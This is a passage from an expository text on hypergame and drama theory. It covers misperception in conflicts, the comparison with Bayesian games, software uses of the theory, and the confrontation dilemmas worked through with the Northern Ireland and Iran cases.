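Now suppose he believes she is happiest when she shares his hobby, while she still believes he has no interest in music. Both go to the boxing and find each other there, as expected, although each is wrong about what the other would like. Sasaki and Kijima point out that this can go on forever, as long as neither volunteers the truth or becomes frustrated enough to ask. They add that the couple may be happier that way, since correcting the error could start an argument about where to go.

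The same kind of stability is more harmful in the arms race. Sasaki and Kijima give a numerical example in which the true game is also a stag hunt, though only some of the players' errors match those of the two states. Its one stable outcome leaves both players worse off than they would be without any misperceptions. Sasaki and Kijima suggest that a third party may need to intervene, because nothing either player sees will give it a reason to revise its beliefs.

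They also prove a limit on the effect of mistaken beliefs. If the players know all the options and are wrong only about one another's preferences, any stable hyper Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the true game. The outcome is an equilibrium in each player's perceived game, so no player can do better in its own perceived game by changing only its own strategy. Since each player is right about its own preferences, it cannot do better by changing in the true game either.

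Fear can therefore hold A and B in an arms race only because mutual arming is already an equilibrium of the stag hunt. If each state preferred to hold back whatever the other did, no belief about the other would make it arm. But an outcome can be an equilibrium of the true game and still not occur. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the two states' beliefs keep them from reaching it.

This result does not extend to the Fall of France. The French had not considered an attack through the Ardennes, so they had no ranking for outcomes that involved one. The actual outcome was missing from their table and could not be an equilibrium of it, so only the looser notion applies. Such a surprise also tends to end the hypergame, since the surprised player learns that its table was incomplete. The couple who missed each other can use what they have learned on their second date, but the French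 command had little left to fight with by the time it learned about the Ardennes.

### Beliefs chosen to fit the outcome

Bennett and Dando knew how the campaign of 1940 had ended when they drew up their tables. Trencsenyi and colleagues say that the originators of hypergame theory developed it to analyse conflicts after the event. A sceptic may object that anyone who knows the outcome and is free to decide what the players believed can always find beliefs that explain it.

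An analyst can explain almost any outcome by attributing suitable beliefs to the players. If a strategy is a player's best reply to some move by the other, the analyst can suppose that the player expects that move in all circumstances. The strategy then belongs to an equilibrium of the game that player perceives. In the stag hunt and in Chicken, both moves are best replies to something, so an analyst can find beliefs that account for all four outcomes without changing the players' own preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is never a best reply, so the analyst can explain it only by saying that the players did not rank the outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma requires.

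Trencsenyi has automated the search with a program that starts from a game and an outcome, generates perceived games that might explain the outcome, and keeps those in which the players' choices make sense. In one test, he used it to explain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players could be selfish, hostile, altruistic or cooperative, and each type ranked the four outcomes differently. The program found four perceived games, in all of which the player is altruistic or cooperative and believes that the other player is also altruistic or cooperative. Since each player could hold any of the four, sixteen second-level hypergames fit this one outcome. Someone who knew only that both players had cooperated could not tell which of the sixteen was right.

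When Trencsenyi ran the program on the Fall of France, it found only one explanation for the German choice, which agreed with Bennett and Dando's. He had already fixed the payoffs and the game as the French saw it, so only the Germans' view of the French options could vary. The answer was unique partly because he had fixed so much. The result would be evidence about 1940 only if historians could support the fixed parts from the records of the time.

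Robert Jervis, in *War and Misperception*, distinguishes misreading a state's motives from misreading the situation it faces. Either error can lead to a wrong prediction, and he observes that it is often hard to tell afterwards which one someone made. When another state behaves in an unwelcome way, decision-makers usually conclude that they had misjudged its motives. An analyst of the arms race could make the same mistake by giving B an ambitious ranking of outcomes to explain missiles that B had built because of pressures A knew nothing about.

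The best defence is evidence about beliefs that does not depend on the outcome. Plous tried to gather such evidence through surveys. They could have counted against the perceptual dilemma by showing that senators wanted only the United States to be armed, or that they believed the Soviet Union had peaceful aims. Minutes, war plans and intelligence reports can provide similar evidence for older conflicts. An analyst can also change the doubtful rankings and check whether the result stays the same, as it does in the two versions of the French perceived game.

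The list of options is harder to defend. Bennett and Dando included the Ardennes because the Germans had attacked there. An analyst advising the French command early in 1940 would have listed Germany's options with the help of officers who had already dismissed that route, and might well have left it out too. But the analyst could have asked which routes the officers had dismissed and what would happen if they were wrong about one. In Bennett and Dando's table, the French do as well with a force ready for the Ardennes as with one in the north if Germany attacks in the north or at the Maginot Line, and they get 3 instead of 0 if Germany comes through the Ardennes. A general who accepted those numbers would have had reason to prepare for an Ardennes attack even if he thought it unlikely. He might not have accepted them, though, since they are right only if keeping the force back would not hurt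 the French in the battle he expected.

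## Hypergames compared with Bayesian games, and their use in computing

Ten years before Bennett coined the term "hypergame", John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (1967) presented a theory of games in which players may be unsure of one another's payoffs, the available strategies, or what the others know. In these "Bayesian games", each player assigns probabilities to the possibilities. If Bayesian games can represent every mistake that a hypergame can, hypergames may be redundant.

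### Types and common priors

Harsanyi described each player as one of several possible types. A type specifies how the player values the outcomes and what probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types. Players know their own type but not the others'. A strategy lists what each type of a player would do, and in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium no player of any type expects to gain by acting differently.

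In the arms race, for example, each state might be frightened, with the stag hunt ranking, or ambitious, with the prisoner's dilemma ranking. An ambitious state always arms. Suppose a frightened state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If a frightened A believes with probability q that B is frightened too, and expects a frightened B to hold back, then holding back is worth 4q to A and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. A should hold back if q is above 2/3. In the hypergame, A was certain that B was ambitious, so q was 0.

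Most work on Bayesian games assumes that the players' probabilities come from a common prior, a probability distribution over the players' types that they all know. Suppose the probability is 0.6 that both states are frightened, 0.15 that only A is, 0.15 that only B is, and 0.1 that both are ambitious. If A is frightened, it knows this, so it puts the probability that B is also frightened at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 0.8. A frightened B reasons the same way, and there is an equilibrium in which both hold back. Players with a common prior can hold different beliefs only if they have different information.

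The arms-race hypergame does not fit the assumption of a common prior. Both states are frightened, and each is certain that the other is ambitious. If they shared a prior, frightened state A could be certain that B was ambitious only if that prior gave zero probability to both states being frightened, which is the actual situation. Theorists still disagree about whether players should be assumed to share a prior. Without that assumption, a Bayesian game can include beliefs as mistaken as these.

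### Translating a hypergame into a Bayesian game

Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, showed how to translate any first-level hypergame into a Bayesian game without a common prior. If one player does not know that another exists, the analyst adds the missing player to the first player's table with a single option, "non-participation". If a player does not know about an option, the analyst adds it to that player's table with an infinitely bad payoff for whoever uses it. The tables then differ only in their payoffs. Each table supplies one type of every player, and a player of a given type is certain that the other players' types come from the same table.

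In one of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, player 1 thinks the game is the prisoner's dilemma and player 2 thinks it is Chicken. In the Bayesian version, each player has a prisoner's dilemma type and a Chicken type. The actual pair is player 1's prisoner's dilemma type and player 2's Chicken type, which neither player thinks is possible. Player 1 defects, while player 2 may cooperate or defect, because each move belongs to one of the two equilibria of Chicken. The two resulting outcomes are also the hyper Nash equilibria of the original hypergame, and they prove that this match holds in general.

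They also translate the best response equilibrium, in which each player's move is the best reply, by that player's own ranking, to what the others actually do. In the example, the only such equilibrium is the outcome in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. For this type of equilibrium, they guarantee an exact match only if everyone knows who the players are and nobody has an option that another player has overlooked. In another example, two best response equilibria become three after translation. In the added one, each player uses an option unknown to the other. The original tables give no payoffs for this outcome, so the translation assigns an arbitrary constant, which makes all of a player's familiar moves look equally good.

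Translating a Bayesian game into a hypergame often fails. A simple hypergame cannot represent a state that is 80 per cent sure its rival is afraid, because every player in it is certain. Different hypergames can also translate into the same Bayesian game, so an analyst who has only the Bayesian game may be unable to recover the original hypergame.

Sasaki and Kijima say that existing Bayesian concepts cannot capture the stable hyper Nash equilibrium, in which every player could have expected what the others do. By their own definitions, this loss seems small, because if everyone knows who the players are, an analyst can find the stable outcomes by looking for Bayesian Nash equilibria in which all of a player's types choose the same action. In the translated arms race, both the frightened and the ambitious types arm, so neither state is surprised, even though each is wrong about the other's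 type.

*Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) extended the translation to players with beliefs about one another's beliefs. Sasaki and Kijima conclude that using the Bayesian version does no harm, but that the hypergame is often easier to build and solve. If a player believes that everyone sees the same game, an analyst can work out that player's reasonable moves from the payoff table of that game alone, whereas the Bayesian version may require best replies for infinitely many types. Hypergames also need only rankings of the outcomes, because each player is certain of its own view. Once players are unsure, the analyst needs probabilities and measured payoffs, which a group discussing a real dispute may be unable to supply.

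### A player who has never thought of an option

Battigalli (2023) notes in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* that theorists informally take the situation described by a Bayesian game to be commonly known, or at least true and commonly believed. The players may not know which types they face, but they know which types are possible and what each could do. This assumption is hard to accept when a player has never thought of one of the options.

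The rock-paper-scissors player who does not know about scissors is an example. In the translation, this player knows about scissors but thinks that anyone who chose it would get a very low payoff. The player chooses paper, as in the hypergame, so the translation predicts a single round correctly. But once the opponent wins with scissors, the translated player has misjudged a payoff and seen an event to which it gave no probability, so Bayes' rule does not determine what it should believe next. The real player has discovered a new move, may think it a good one, and can use it in the next round. Sasaki and Kijima accept that the translation can mislead an analyst who wants to follow such changes.

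They add that a hypergame does not show why an option is missing either. A player may have considered it and ruled it out, or may never have thought of it. The French command in 1940 had ruled out an attack through the Ardennes, so Harsanyi's approach suits this hypergame better than it suits rock-paper-scissors. The distinction matters to an adviser, who can ask an officer how sure he is about a route he has dismissed but cannot get odds from him on a move he has never imagined.

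Later theorists developed games with unawareness to deal with this problem. In Yossi Feinberg's version, each player's view of the game may leave out options, and so may each player's view of another's view. These views must be consistent, so if A believes that B knows about an option, for instance, A must know about it too. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo describe the game as each player sees it at every point in play, so a player's view can expand when someone makes an unfamiliar move. They also allow a player to suspect that the other has a move the player cannot identify. In such a game, a French general could prepare for an attack from an unexpected direction without knowing which one.

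Models of games with unawareness resemble hypergames, but they have explicit rules about what a player can think about and how that changes. They are better tools for theorists studying unawareness than Bennett's original tables. The main advantage of hypergames is their simplicity, especially for people who can say what they think the other side wants but cannot put probabilities on it.

### Hypergames for programs

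*Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) treats human, mechanical and artificial players as interchangeable in its models. A program, however, has to choose a move as well as understand the conflict better. Russell Vane addressed this in his 2000 doctoral thesis with the hypergame normal form, a table that one player uses to plan against another. He developed the approach further with Paul Lehner, and their paper on it, *Using Hypergames to Increase Planned Payoff and Reduce Risk*, appeared in a journal on software agents.

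In *Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies*, Vane (2005) works through an example in which a fire at a shopping mall may be a trap for the firefighters. The planner lists the attackers' possible tactics across the top of a grid and gives each response a payoff against each tactic. The planner then describes several kinds of attacker, estimates how likely each kind is to use each tactic, and weights the kinds by how plausible they seem. The table below shows the four kinds of attacker to which Vane gave any weight, and two of his five responses.

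| | Weight | Fire only | Fire and ambush | Fire and bomber | Fire, ambush and bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bomber | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell that wants to stay hidden | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell willing to fight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Combined forecast** | | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.215 | 0.005 |
| Payoff if firefighters rush in | | −1 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
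| Payoff if they go in cautiously with police and a SWAT team | | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

Multiplying each payoff by its forecast probability and adding up gives −2.24 for rushing in and −2.095 for the cautious response, which is the best of the five. The forecast may be wrong, though, so Vane combines this expected value (EV) with the worst payoff the response could bring (W):

HEU = (1 − g) × EV + g × W

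HEU stands for hypergame expected utility. The number g, which Trencsenyi and colleagues describe as the fear of being outguessed, runs from 0 for complete confidence in the forecast to 1 for none. In a second version of the example, reports from guards and cameras suggest that an ambush is less likely, and the expected value of rushing the firefighters in rises to −1.98, just above −2.01 for caution. But the worst result of rushing in is −5, against −3 for caution. By this formula, rushing in is therefore better only if g is below about 0.015, which means the commander must be almost certain of the forecast.

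Vane's weights work much like the probabilities of types in a Bayesian game, and he uses measured payoffs, so he brings back the numbers that Bennett's tables avoided. Unlike Harsanyi, he does not require the attackers' behaviour to be a best reply. The planner supplies a forecast of it, so the method is close to ordinary decision-making under uncertainty. Vane admits that he chose the payoffs without deep knowledge of firefighting. He proposes the method as an aid to human planners and supports it with calculations, but reports no trial in which planners used it.

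### What programmers kept of the theory

Trencsenyi and colleagues surveyed the use of hypergame theory in software, including only studies in which hypergames could guide an agent's own reasoning or behaviour. The first version of the survey covered 44 studies, and a later one, based on a search in April 2026, covers 49. Cybersecurity is the largest field, and the others include robotics, social simulation and communications. Many of the security studies concern deception. For example, a defender might set up a decoy computer so that the attacker plans around a network that does not exist. One robotics study models drivers who cannot see a vehicle hidden behind another.

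Twenty-two of the 49 studies are theoretical, 12 are experiments in controlled settings, and 15 are practical applications tested in realistic simulations or settings inspired by real life. Nine of those 15 use simplified versions of the theory. Some give agents their own perceived games without building the full set of beliefs about beliefs, and others use only Vane's expected-utility calculation. Trencsenyi and colleagues conclude that practical uses need something more concrete than the full analytical theory. Only 11 studies, all in cybersecurity, rely on the hypergame normal form alone. Trencsenyi's team suggests that its fixed table may be too rigid for other kinds of agent.

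Another obstacle is that programmers have no common language for describing hypergames. Trencsenyi proposed one in December 2025. He also proposed searching for beliefs that could explain an observed outcome, which he calls hypergame rationalisation. He uses answer-set programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver lists every solution that meets them. For example, one condition might be that each player's move belongs to a Nash equilibrium of the game as that player perceives it.

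The language covers only two-player games and beliefs up to the second level, and its players cannot imagine options that do not exist. It also leaves out probabilities, so the program cannot rank the explanations it finds. An analyst with a Bayesian model could give each explanation a starting probability and revise it as evidence came in, though someone would first have to justify those starting probabilities.

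Such programs show that hypergame theory is exact enough for a computer to use, at least in small or simplified cases, but not that it helps people in a meeting. A programmer who builds both sides of a simulation can specify what each agent perceives, or work it out from the agent's sensors. People discussing a real dispute have to find out what the other side believes, and may disagree about what they themselves want. If a simulated defender loses fewer computers after using a hypergame, the result shows only that the calculation worked against that simulated attacker.

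The survey could not have settled the question in any case, because it excluded 74 works that used hypergames only from an analyst's point of view, or in ways that did not affect an agent's own actions or perceptions. Any evidence about analysts and their clients is more likely to be in those 74 works than in the 49 that remained.

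## Drama theory and its dilemmas

The players in a game or a hypergame choose their moves without talking to each other. In most real disputes, people talk before they act, sometimes for years, and the talk may change what they want and what they think they can do. Drama theory models this talk and its effects.

Ordinary game theory deliberately leaves out changes in what the players want and what they can do. In chess, for example, players are assumed to want to win throughout the game and cannot invent new moves. Howard thought a conflict was more like a play, in which people lose their tempers, change their minds and think of new things to do. Drama theorists therefore call the parties "characters".

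Drama theory starts from game theory. The analyst first treats the parties' options and preferences as fixed, and looks for cases where acting on those preferences would be self-defeating. A rational driver in Chicken loses to a reckless one because nobody believes the rational driver would choose to crash. Two rational prisoners do badly because neither can believe the other's promise to stay silent. According to drama theory, people become emotional when they run into these difficulties, and change the game to escape them.

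### How an episode unfolds

A drama consists of episodes. In the scene-setting phase of an episode, some event or authority presents the parties with a problem. The facts then need to stay much the same while they talk, since new information could undo any understanding they reach. Howard describes an army chief of staff who ensured this by locking two feuding politicians in a hotel room, with the phones cut off, until they could agree.

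In the build-up, the parties tell each other what they want and what they will do if they don't get it. A party's position is the scenario it publicly asks the others to accept, and it usually includes promises as well as demands. Its stated intention, which older texts call its fallback, is what it says it will do if the others do not accept its position. The threatened future is the scenario that follows if every party carries out its stated intention.

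Positions and stated intentions are public, so they may be insincere. A party can also convey an intention while denying it. Howard imagines a Russian president who says he has no intention of invading a certain country, but that it should still drop its anti-Russian policies. The country would understand the threat, whether or not it believed the president would carry it out.

Howard's analysis of the Northern Ireland peace talks shows how these ideas fit together. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) was fighting to end British rule, while the Unionists wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. Britain, backing the Unionists, insisted that the IRA hand in some weapons before its political wing, Sinn Fein, could join the talks. An IRA ceasefire collapsed early in 1996 because of this demand. When Tony Blair became prime minister in 1997, the parties had declared the following positions and intentions.

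| | IRA's position | British and Unionist position | Threatened future |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA ceases fire | Yes | Yes | No |
| IRA hands in weapons first | No | Yes | No |
| Britain admits Sinn Fein to the talks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unionists quit the talks | No | No | No |

Parties can confront each other without agreeing on anything or even using the same words (one side's "freedom fighters" may be the other's "terrorists"), but they need common knowledge of what each of them means. Howard remarks that a gun is no use as a threat against someone who takes it for a popsicle. He calls this shared understanding the "common reference frame" and expects it to be simple, because people can be sure of sharing only a simple one.

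The parties' shared picture of the conflict may be false. If one party conceals a weapon, the picture omits one of that party's real options, and two parties may even negotiate within a picture that neither believes. A hypergame analyst would draw the parties' private beliefs as separate tables, whereas a drama theorist starts from the one table that the parties use when they talk to each other and can fill in much of it from public statements.

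The build-up ends when the parties have declared what they regard as their final positions and intentions. If they all take the same position and trust one another to carry it out, they have solved their problem, at least within their shared picture of it. Otherwise they reach the climax, which Howard calls a "moment of truth". To avoid the threatened future, somebody has to change a position or an intention, come to want something different, or bring in a new option or a new party. The parties then return to the build-up with a different game, and may repeat the cycle many times.

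If nobody changes enough, the parties stop talking, and each decides alone whether to carry out its stated intention. Howard accepts that ordinary game theory suits this decision. Some parties back down even at this stage, so the threatened future does not always happen.

Parties that agree enter the resolution phase, where they go through the details. They may find a new disagreement there and return to the build-up. A party may also break its word later, when it has to act on the agreement.

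### The six original dilemmas

In drama theory, a dilemma is a feature of the declared positions and intentions that undermines a party's credibility or its ability to persuade. The original theory has six dilemmas. The conditions for each, given below, follow Bennett and apply to party A in a confrontation with party B.

| Dilemma | A has it if | What A finds difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | A has an improvement from its own position | Convincing B that A will keep its promise |
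| Trust | B has an improvement from A's position | Relying on B, even if B agrees |
| Deterrence | A's stated intention leaves B able to reach a scenario that B prefers to A's position | Putting B under pressure to agree |
| Rejection | B's position is no worse for A than the threatened future | Holding out against B's position |
| Threat | A has an improvement from the threatened future to a scenario other than B's position | Convincing B that A will carry out its threat |
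| Positioning | A likes B's position at least as much as its own | Arguing against B's position |

In the strict version of the theory, a move that leaves a party exactly as well off also counts as an improvement. Howard's 1999 book calls the rejection dilemma the "inducement" dilemma.

In the arms race with prisoner's dilemma preferences, suppose both states propose that neither build missiles, and threaten to build them if the proposal fails. Each could do better by building alone than by keeping the agreement, so each has a cooperation dilemma. Each also has a trust dilemma, because the other could do the same. Their threats are credible, since neither wants to be the only state without missiles.

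The dilemmas change if each state demands to build while the other holds back. Neither is tempted to depart from its own demand, so the cooperation dilemmas disappear. But each would rather have an arms race than accept the other's demand, so both face a deterrence dilemma. The trust dilemmas remain, because a state that gave in would be tempted to build after all.

In Chicken, each driver usually demands that the other swerve. Both have rejection dilemmas because each would rather swerve alone than crash, so neither can easily convince the other that they would go through with a crash. Neither has a deterrence dilemma, because a crash is bad enough to deter both. Under Howard's definition, both also have threat dilemmas, since either could improve on the crash by swerving. Bennett reserves that term for a party tempted by something other than its opponent's position. For example, a state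 that threatens a total trade embargo might prefer the embargo to giving in, but prefer a token embargo to both.

The stag hunt has no dilemmas if both hunters propose to hunt the stag and each knows that the other likes this best. A trust dilemma appears only if one hunter thinks that the other would rather leave to hunt a hare.

Bennett's example of a deterrence dilemma is a husband who threatens his wife with divorce unless she stops seeing another man. She may not want a divorce, but it could leave her free to do something she prefers to meeting his demand, in which case his threat would fail even if he were sincere.

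Howard finds that in Northern Ireland, Britain began with both a deterrence dilemma and a rejection dilemma. The deterrence dilemma arose because the IRA preferred the threatened future to Britain's position, as it could not have kept its own members in line if it had disarmed before the talks. The rejection dilemma arose because Britain preferred the IRA's position to the threatened future. The IRA had neither dilemma. Blair's government then adopted the IRA's position and made it known that the talks would go ahead without the Unionists if necessary.

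This reversed the pressure. The threatened future was now a negotiation between Britain and Sinn Fein without the Unionists, which suited the IRA but alarmed the Unionists, who now faced the deterrence and rejection dilemmas. Britain now faced a positioning dilemma because it still preferred the Unionists' position to the one it was defending. Its ministers could hardly say that the IRA's proposal was better, so they argued that the Unionists' was unrealistic. The Unionists gave way, and all-party talks began.

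### When no dilemma remains

Howard (1994), in *Drama Theory and Its Relation to Game Theory. Part 2*, formally modelled how parties' reactions to such difficulties transform a conflict. The central theorem is that if no party has any of the six dilemmas left, all the parties hold the same position, and no group of them could abandon it without leaving at least one of its own members worse off.

The theorem includes groups because parties can be tempted jointly. Howard describes a heavy drinker who promises his wife that he will stop, but has a friend who would happily supply him. If the husband can get drink only through the friend, he cannot break the promise alone, but he and the friend can together reach a scenario they both prefer. Under the theorem, this is a cooperation dilemma for the husband.

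Suppose A and B hold different positions. If A likes B's position at least as much as the threatened future, A has a rejection dilemma. If A prefers the threatened future, B has a deterrence dilemma, because B's threat puts no pressure on A. One of these must be true, so parties without dilemmas must share a position.

If a group of parties could move from the shared position, p, to another scenario, s, by changing only their own options, and every member liked s at least as much as p, then each member would have a cooperation dilemma. If there are no cooperation dilemmas, then whenever a group could make such a change, at least one member must strictly prefer p to the resulting scenario. Game theorists call p a strict, strong equilibrium. It is strong because it holds against groups as well as single players, and strict because it rules out even moves that would leave every member equally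 well off.

A threat dilemma could still exist at p, but it would no longer matter, because parties who trust one another to carry out an agreement do not need their threats.

The theorem assumes that every party can compare any two scenarios and that each position settles every option. Real positions often leave some options open. Bennett notes that the British government had committed itself to any constitutional arrangement for Northern Ireland that was freely agreed, so its position could be compatible with another party's without being identical. The theorem also applies only to the parties' shared view of the conflict, so a successful lie can remove a dilemma from that view without removing the temptation. For example, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publicly committed to their 1939 pact when Germany invaded in June 1941.

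The theorem shows in which of the three small games talk alone can be enough to remove the dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma has no strict, strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual building and both states would do better if they stopped together. Whatever positions the states take, at least one dilemma will remain until their options or preferences change. Chicken has two strict, strong equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves, so the drivers can escape their dilemmas if one gives in, even if their preferences stay the same. The stag hunt has only one, in which both hunters go for the stag.

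The theorem does not guarantee a peaceful ending. Howard describes two countries that each convince themselves they prefer war to accepting the other's demands. Each then makes worse threats to frighten the other into giving way, and each hardens further in response. Eventually both prefer war to any compromise. War is then a shared position that neither is tempted to leave, so it satisfies the theorem just as a treaty would.

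An agreement that has no dilemmas in one table may also look less secure in a more detailed one. For example, a boundary that satisfies everyone on a small map may cut through somebody's field on a larger one. Howard thinks negotiators often reach agreement by keeping the terms general and leaving many of the details for their subordinates to fight over.

### Doubts and the three later dilemmas

To find the six dilemmas, an analyst has to know how the parties rank the scenarios. A later version of drama theory, DT2, records what the parties doubt instead. Bryant (2009), in *Dilemma elimination for achieving compliance*, describes it as simpler but no less powerful. Each party declares a position and a stated intention, and expresses doubts about what the others have declared. There are three dilemmas:

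- A has a persuasion dilemma if it has no doubt that another party will act against A's position.
- A has a rejection dilemma if others doubt that A will act against their position, for instance by carrying out a threat.
- A has a trust dilemma if it doubts that another party will carry out its part of A's position or of a position they share.

Some of the older dilemmas reappear under new names. When B doubts A's promise, the older theory assigns A a cooperation dilemma if A is tempted to break it, while the later theory assigns B a trust dilemma. Doubts about a threat now lead to a rejection dilemma, whether the party making the threat would rather give in or do something else. The positioning dilemma has no obvious counterpart, because it concerns a party's preferences rather than anyone's doubts.

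Bryant demonstrates the method on the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme as it stood in 2009. Western governments had offered Iran support for a peaceful nuclear programme, and some relief from trade sanctions, if it suspended uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors. Bryant reduces this to two options.

| | Threatened future | Iran's position | West's position | Iran's dilemmas | West's dilemmas |
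|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran halts its nuclear programme | No | No | Yes, but the West doubts it | None | Persuasion |
| West imposes more sanctions | Yes, but Iran doubts it | No | No | None | Rejection |

The West has a persuasion dilemma because it has no doubt that Iran will continue its programme. It also has a rejection dilemma because Iran doubts that the West will impose the sanctions. Iran has no dilemmas, so it is under no pressure to move. The West also doubts that Iran would halt the programme even if it said it would. Bryant lists no trust dilemma here, since Iran has not offered to halt, but this doubt would become one if Iran accepted the West's position.

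President Obama then offered talks between Iran and six powers (the permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany). He added that more sanctions would follow if the talks had made no progress by the end of the year. Bryant argues that the offer and the deadline together could remove Iran's doubt about the sanctions. The board would then look like this.

| | Threatened future | Iran's position | West's position | Iran's dilemmas | West's dilemmas |
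|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran halts its nuclear programme | No | No | Yes, but the West doubts it | None | Persuasion |
| Iran holds talks with the West | Not declared | Not declared | Yes | None | None |
| West imposes more sanctions | Yes | No | No | Persuasion | None |

The West no longer has a rejection dilemma. Iran now has a persuasion dilemma, because it wants to avoid further sanctions and no longer doubts that they are coming. The new option of holding talks creates no dilemma while Iran has not said whether it will attend.

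Bryant chose simplified options to illustrate the method, and the doubts on the board are his reading of the dispute. The board cannot show whether a deadline set by Obama actually removed any doubt in Tehran. It also treats all dilemmas alike. Even if Iran fully expected the sanctions, it might prefer enduring them to halting the programme. In the older theory, the West would then have a deterrence dilemma, and making the same sanctions more believable would not help. In the later version, this problem appears only as the West's remaining persuasion dilemma, and the analyst must work out from other evidence why Iran will not halt the programme.

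### Ways out of a dilemma

A party can get rid of most dilemmas by giving up its position and accepting its opponent's. Bryant warns that the opponent may not believe this change of heart. If the change is genuine, the party may feel despair, and later resentment or a desire for revenge. The other ways out depend on the dilemma. The emotions in the table are those that Howard and Bennett associate with the corresponding dilemmas in the older version.

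| Dilemma | Ways out that keep most of the position | Emotion said to accompany them |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Make the position more attractive to the other party | Sympathy and goodwill |
| | Make the other party's present course more costly | Anger and indignation, often with a belief that the other party is evil |
| Rejection | Make the threat believable by finding reasons to prefer it, or by removing the choice to back down | Anger, defiance, or a feeling of being forced into it |
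| | Work towards a compromise with the other party | Goodwill |
| Trust | Remove the other party's temptation to cheat, for example by monitoring it and arranging automatic penalties | Goodwill |
| | Add something to the agreement that makes it worth keeping | Goodwill |

To deal with its persuasion dilemma, the West could offer Iran more help with civilian nuclear power. Bryant's harsher suggestion is to encourage Israel to make "hawkish gestures". A party may try both approaches at once. Bennett thinks this is logically sound but psychologically very difficult, because the party has to insist that a deal would benefit everyone while vilifying the people it wants to make the deal with. Howard is more hopeful, and compares it to the good cop, bad cop routine. If the threatened party believes its interests will be safe in a settlement, its hardliners will find it harder to argue for escalation.

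Rejection dilemmas produce familiar rhetoric. A union leader who prefers a poor offer to a strike might say that the members would never accept the offer. A government may say that it has already sacrificed too much to turn back. Such statements give an opponent reason to think the speaker cannot retreat, or no longer wants to.

Howard combines automatic penalties with goodwill because the penalties exist to support an agreement. He imagines a commander telling a militia that a satellite will spot any roadblock it puts back, and that rocket fire will follow automatically. The commander should say this in a friendly tone, as though he expects the militia to cooperate and the rockets to stay unused.

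### Whether emotion changes what people want

The theorem needs no assumptions about feelings. It describes a state without dilemmas but does not imply that anyone will reach it. To argue that people will, Howard relies on the psychological hypothesis that dilemmas arouse predictable emotions, which push people to change their preferences, options or positions in ways that remove the dilemmas. People then look for reasons and evidence to justify the change.

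The causes are difficult to separate. Howard says that Western countries quickly came to see Saddam Hussein as a monster after he invaded Kuwait, more so than comparable rulers, because they needed to threaten him with force. But the invasion itself might have made them angry before they faced any dilemma, and that anger could have been why they took such a firm position.

Anyone who wants others to believe a threat has a reason to look angry, whether or not they are. Bennett accepts that people can fake emotions and changes of preference, but replies that faking has drawbacks and that an analyst still has to understand what a genuine change would involve. Howard adds that if genuine change never happened, nobody would believe a fake one. This is a fair argument that such changes are possible, but it does not show how common they are. Howard also says that a convincing pretence removes a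 dilemma from the parties' shared picture just as a real change would. If so, an observer of the negotiations cannot tell which has happened.

Since everybody has a reason to fake, people have reason to disbelieve each other. Howard thinks that they overcome this disbelief with arguments and evidence, or by doing something they cannot undo. The drinker might tell his friend to leave the house. But this would make his promise more believable even if he wanted a drink as much as ever, because a drink would be harder to get. Schelling had already described many such tactics, such as a driver in Chicken throwing away the steering wheel. They work by removing an option, and an analyst can explain them without supposing that anyone's preferences have changed.

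The hypothesis is also hard to refute because Howard allows for so many emotional displays. Anger can make a threat credible, but so can calm, since a person who would carry out the threat anyway doesn't need to get worked up. Howard applies both ideas to the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke, who confronted Serb leaders in 1995. He writes that Holbrooke "must have expressed" anger, and notes that an expressionless face can express it. A few pages later he suggests that Holbrooke may have shown no emotion on purpose, so no behaviour in that meeting could have counted against the theory.

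Changes of mind raise the same difficulty. A party with a persuasion dilemma may give up its position, improve its offer, make harsher threats or deceive its opponent, and an analyst who already knows which of these happened can always say that the dilemma caused it. Howard knew how the Northern Ireland talks had turned out when he attributed Blair's change of position to Britain's deterrence dilemma. The previous government had faced the same dilemma and had not changed its position. Howard mentions the usual explanation, that it needed Unionist votes to keep its majority in Parliament, but thinks this might not have been enough to prevent a change without the positioning dilemma that a change would have created. The need for Unionist votes explains the difference at least as well, and more simply.

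Bennett says that the philosopher Karl Popper's work left him worried about theories that can explain anything but make no predictions. He answers that an analyst can identify the dilemmas from public statements during a dispute and write down what each party might do about them. Later events can then favour some of these possibilities over others. This prevents the analyst from adjusting the dilemmas to fit the outcome, though a long enough list of possible responses will still fit almost any outcome.

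Howard's remarks about tone suggest a stricter test. If he is right, the same threat should come with anger when a party is trying to force an opponent to accept its position, and with goodwill when it is trying to hold a partner to an agreement. Researchers could collect threats of both kinds, hide the context, and ask people to rate the tone. This would show only whether the expected emotions appear. To find out whether those emotions change preferences, researchers would also have to ask the parties privately, when they had nothing to gain by pretending, how they ranked the scenarios before and after the climax.

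An adviser can use the list of dilemmas even if the hypothesis about emotion is wrong. In 2009, for example, the West had to convince Iran that the sanctions were coming, and Obama could do this by setting a deadline, whether or not he was angry.

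## Confrontation analysis in peace operations and policy work

In early 1997, Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) commissioned Howard to find out how commanders on peace missions might use confrontation analysis. He interviewed British officers who had served in Bosnia and reported his findings to the agency. He then turned the research into a book, which a US Department of Defense research programme published in 1999.

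### A campaign as a sequence of confrontations

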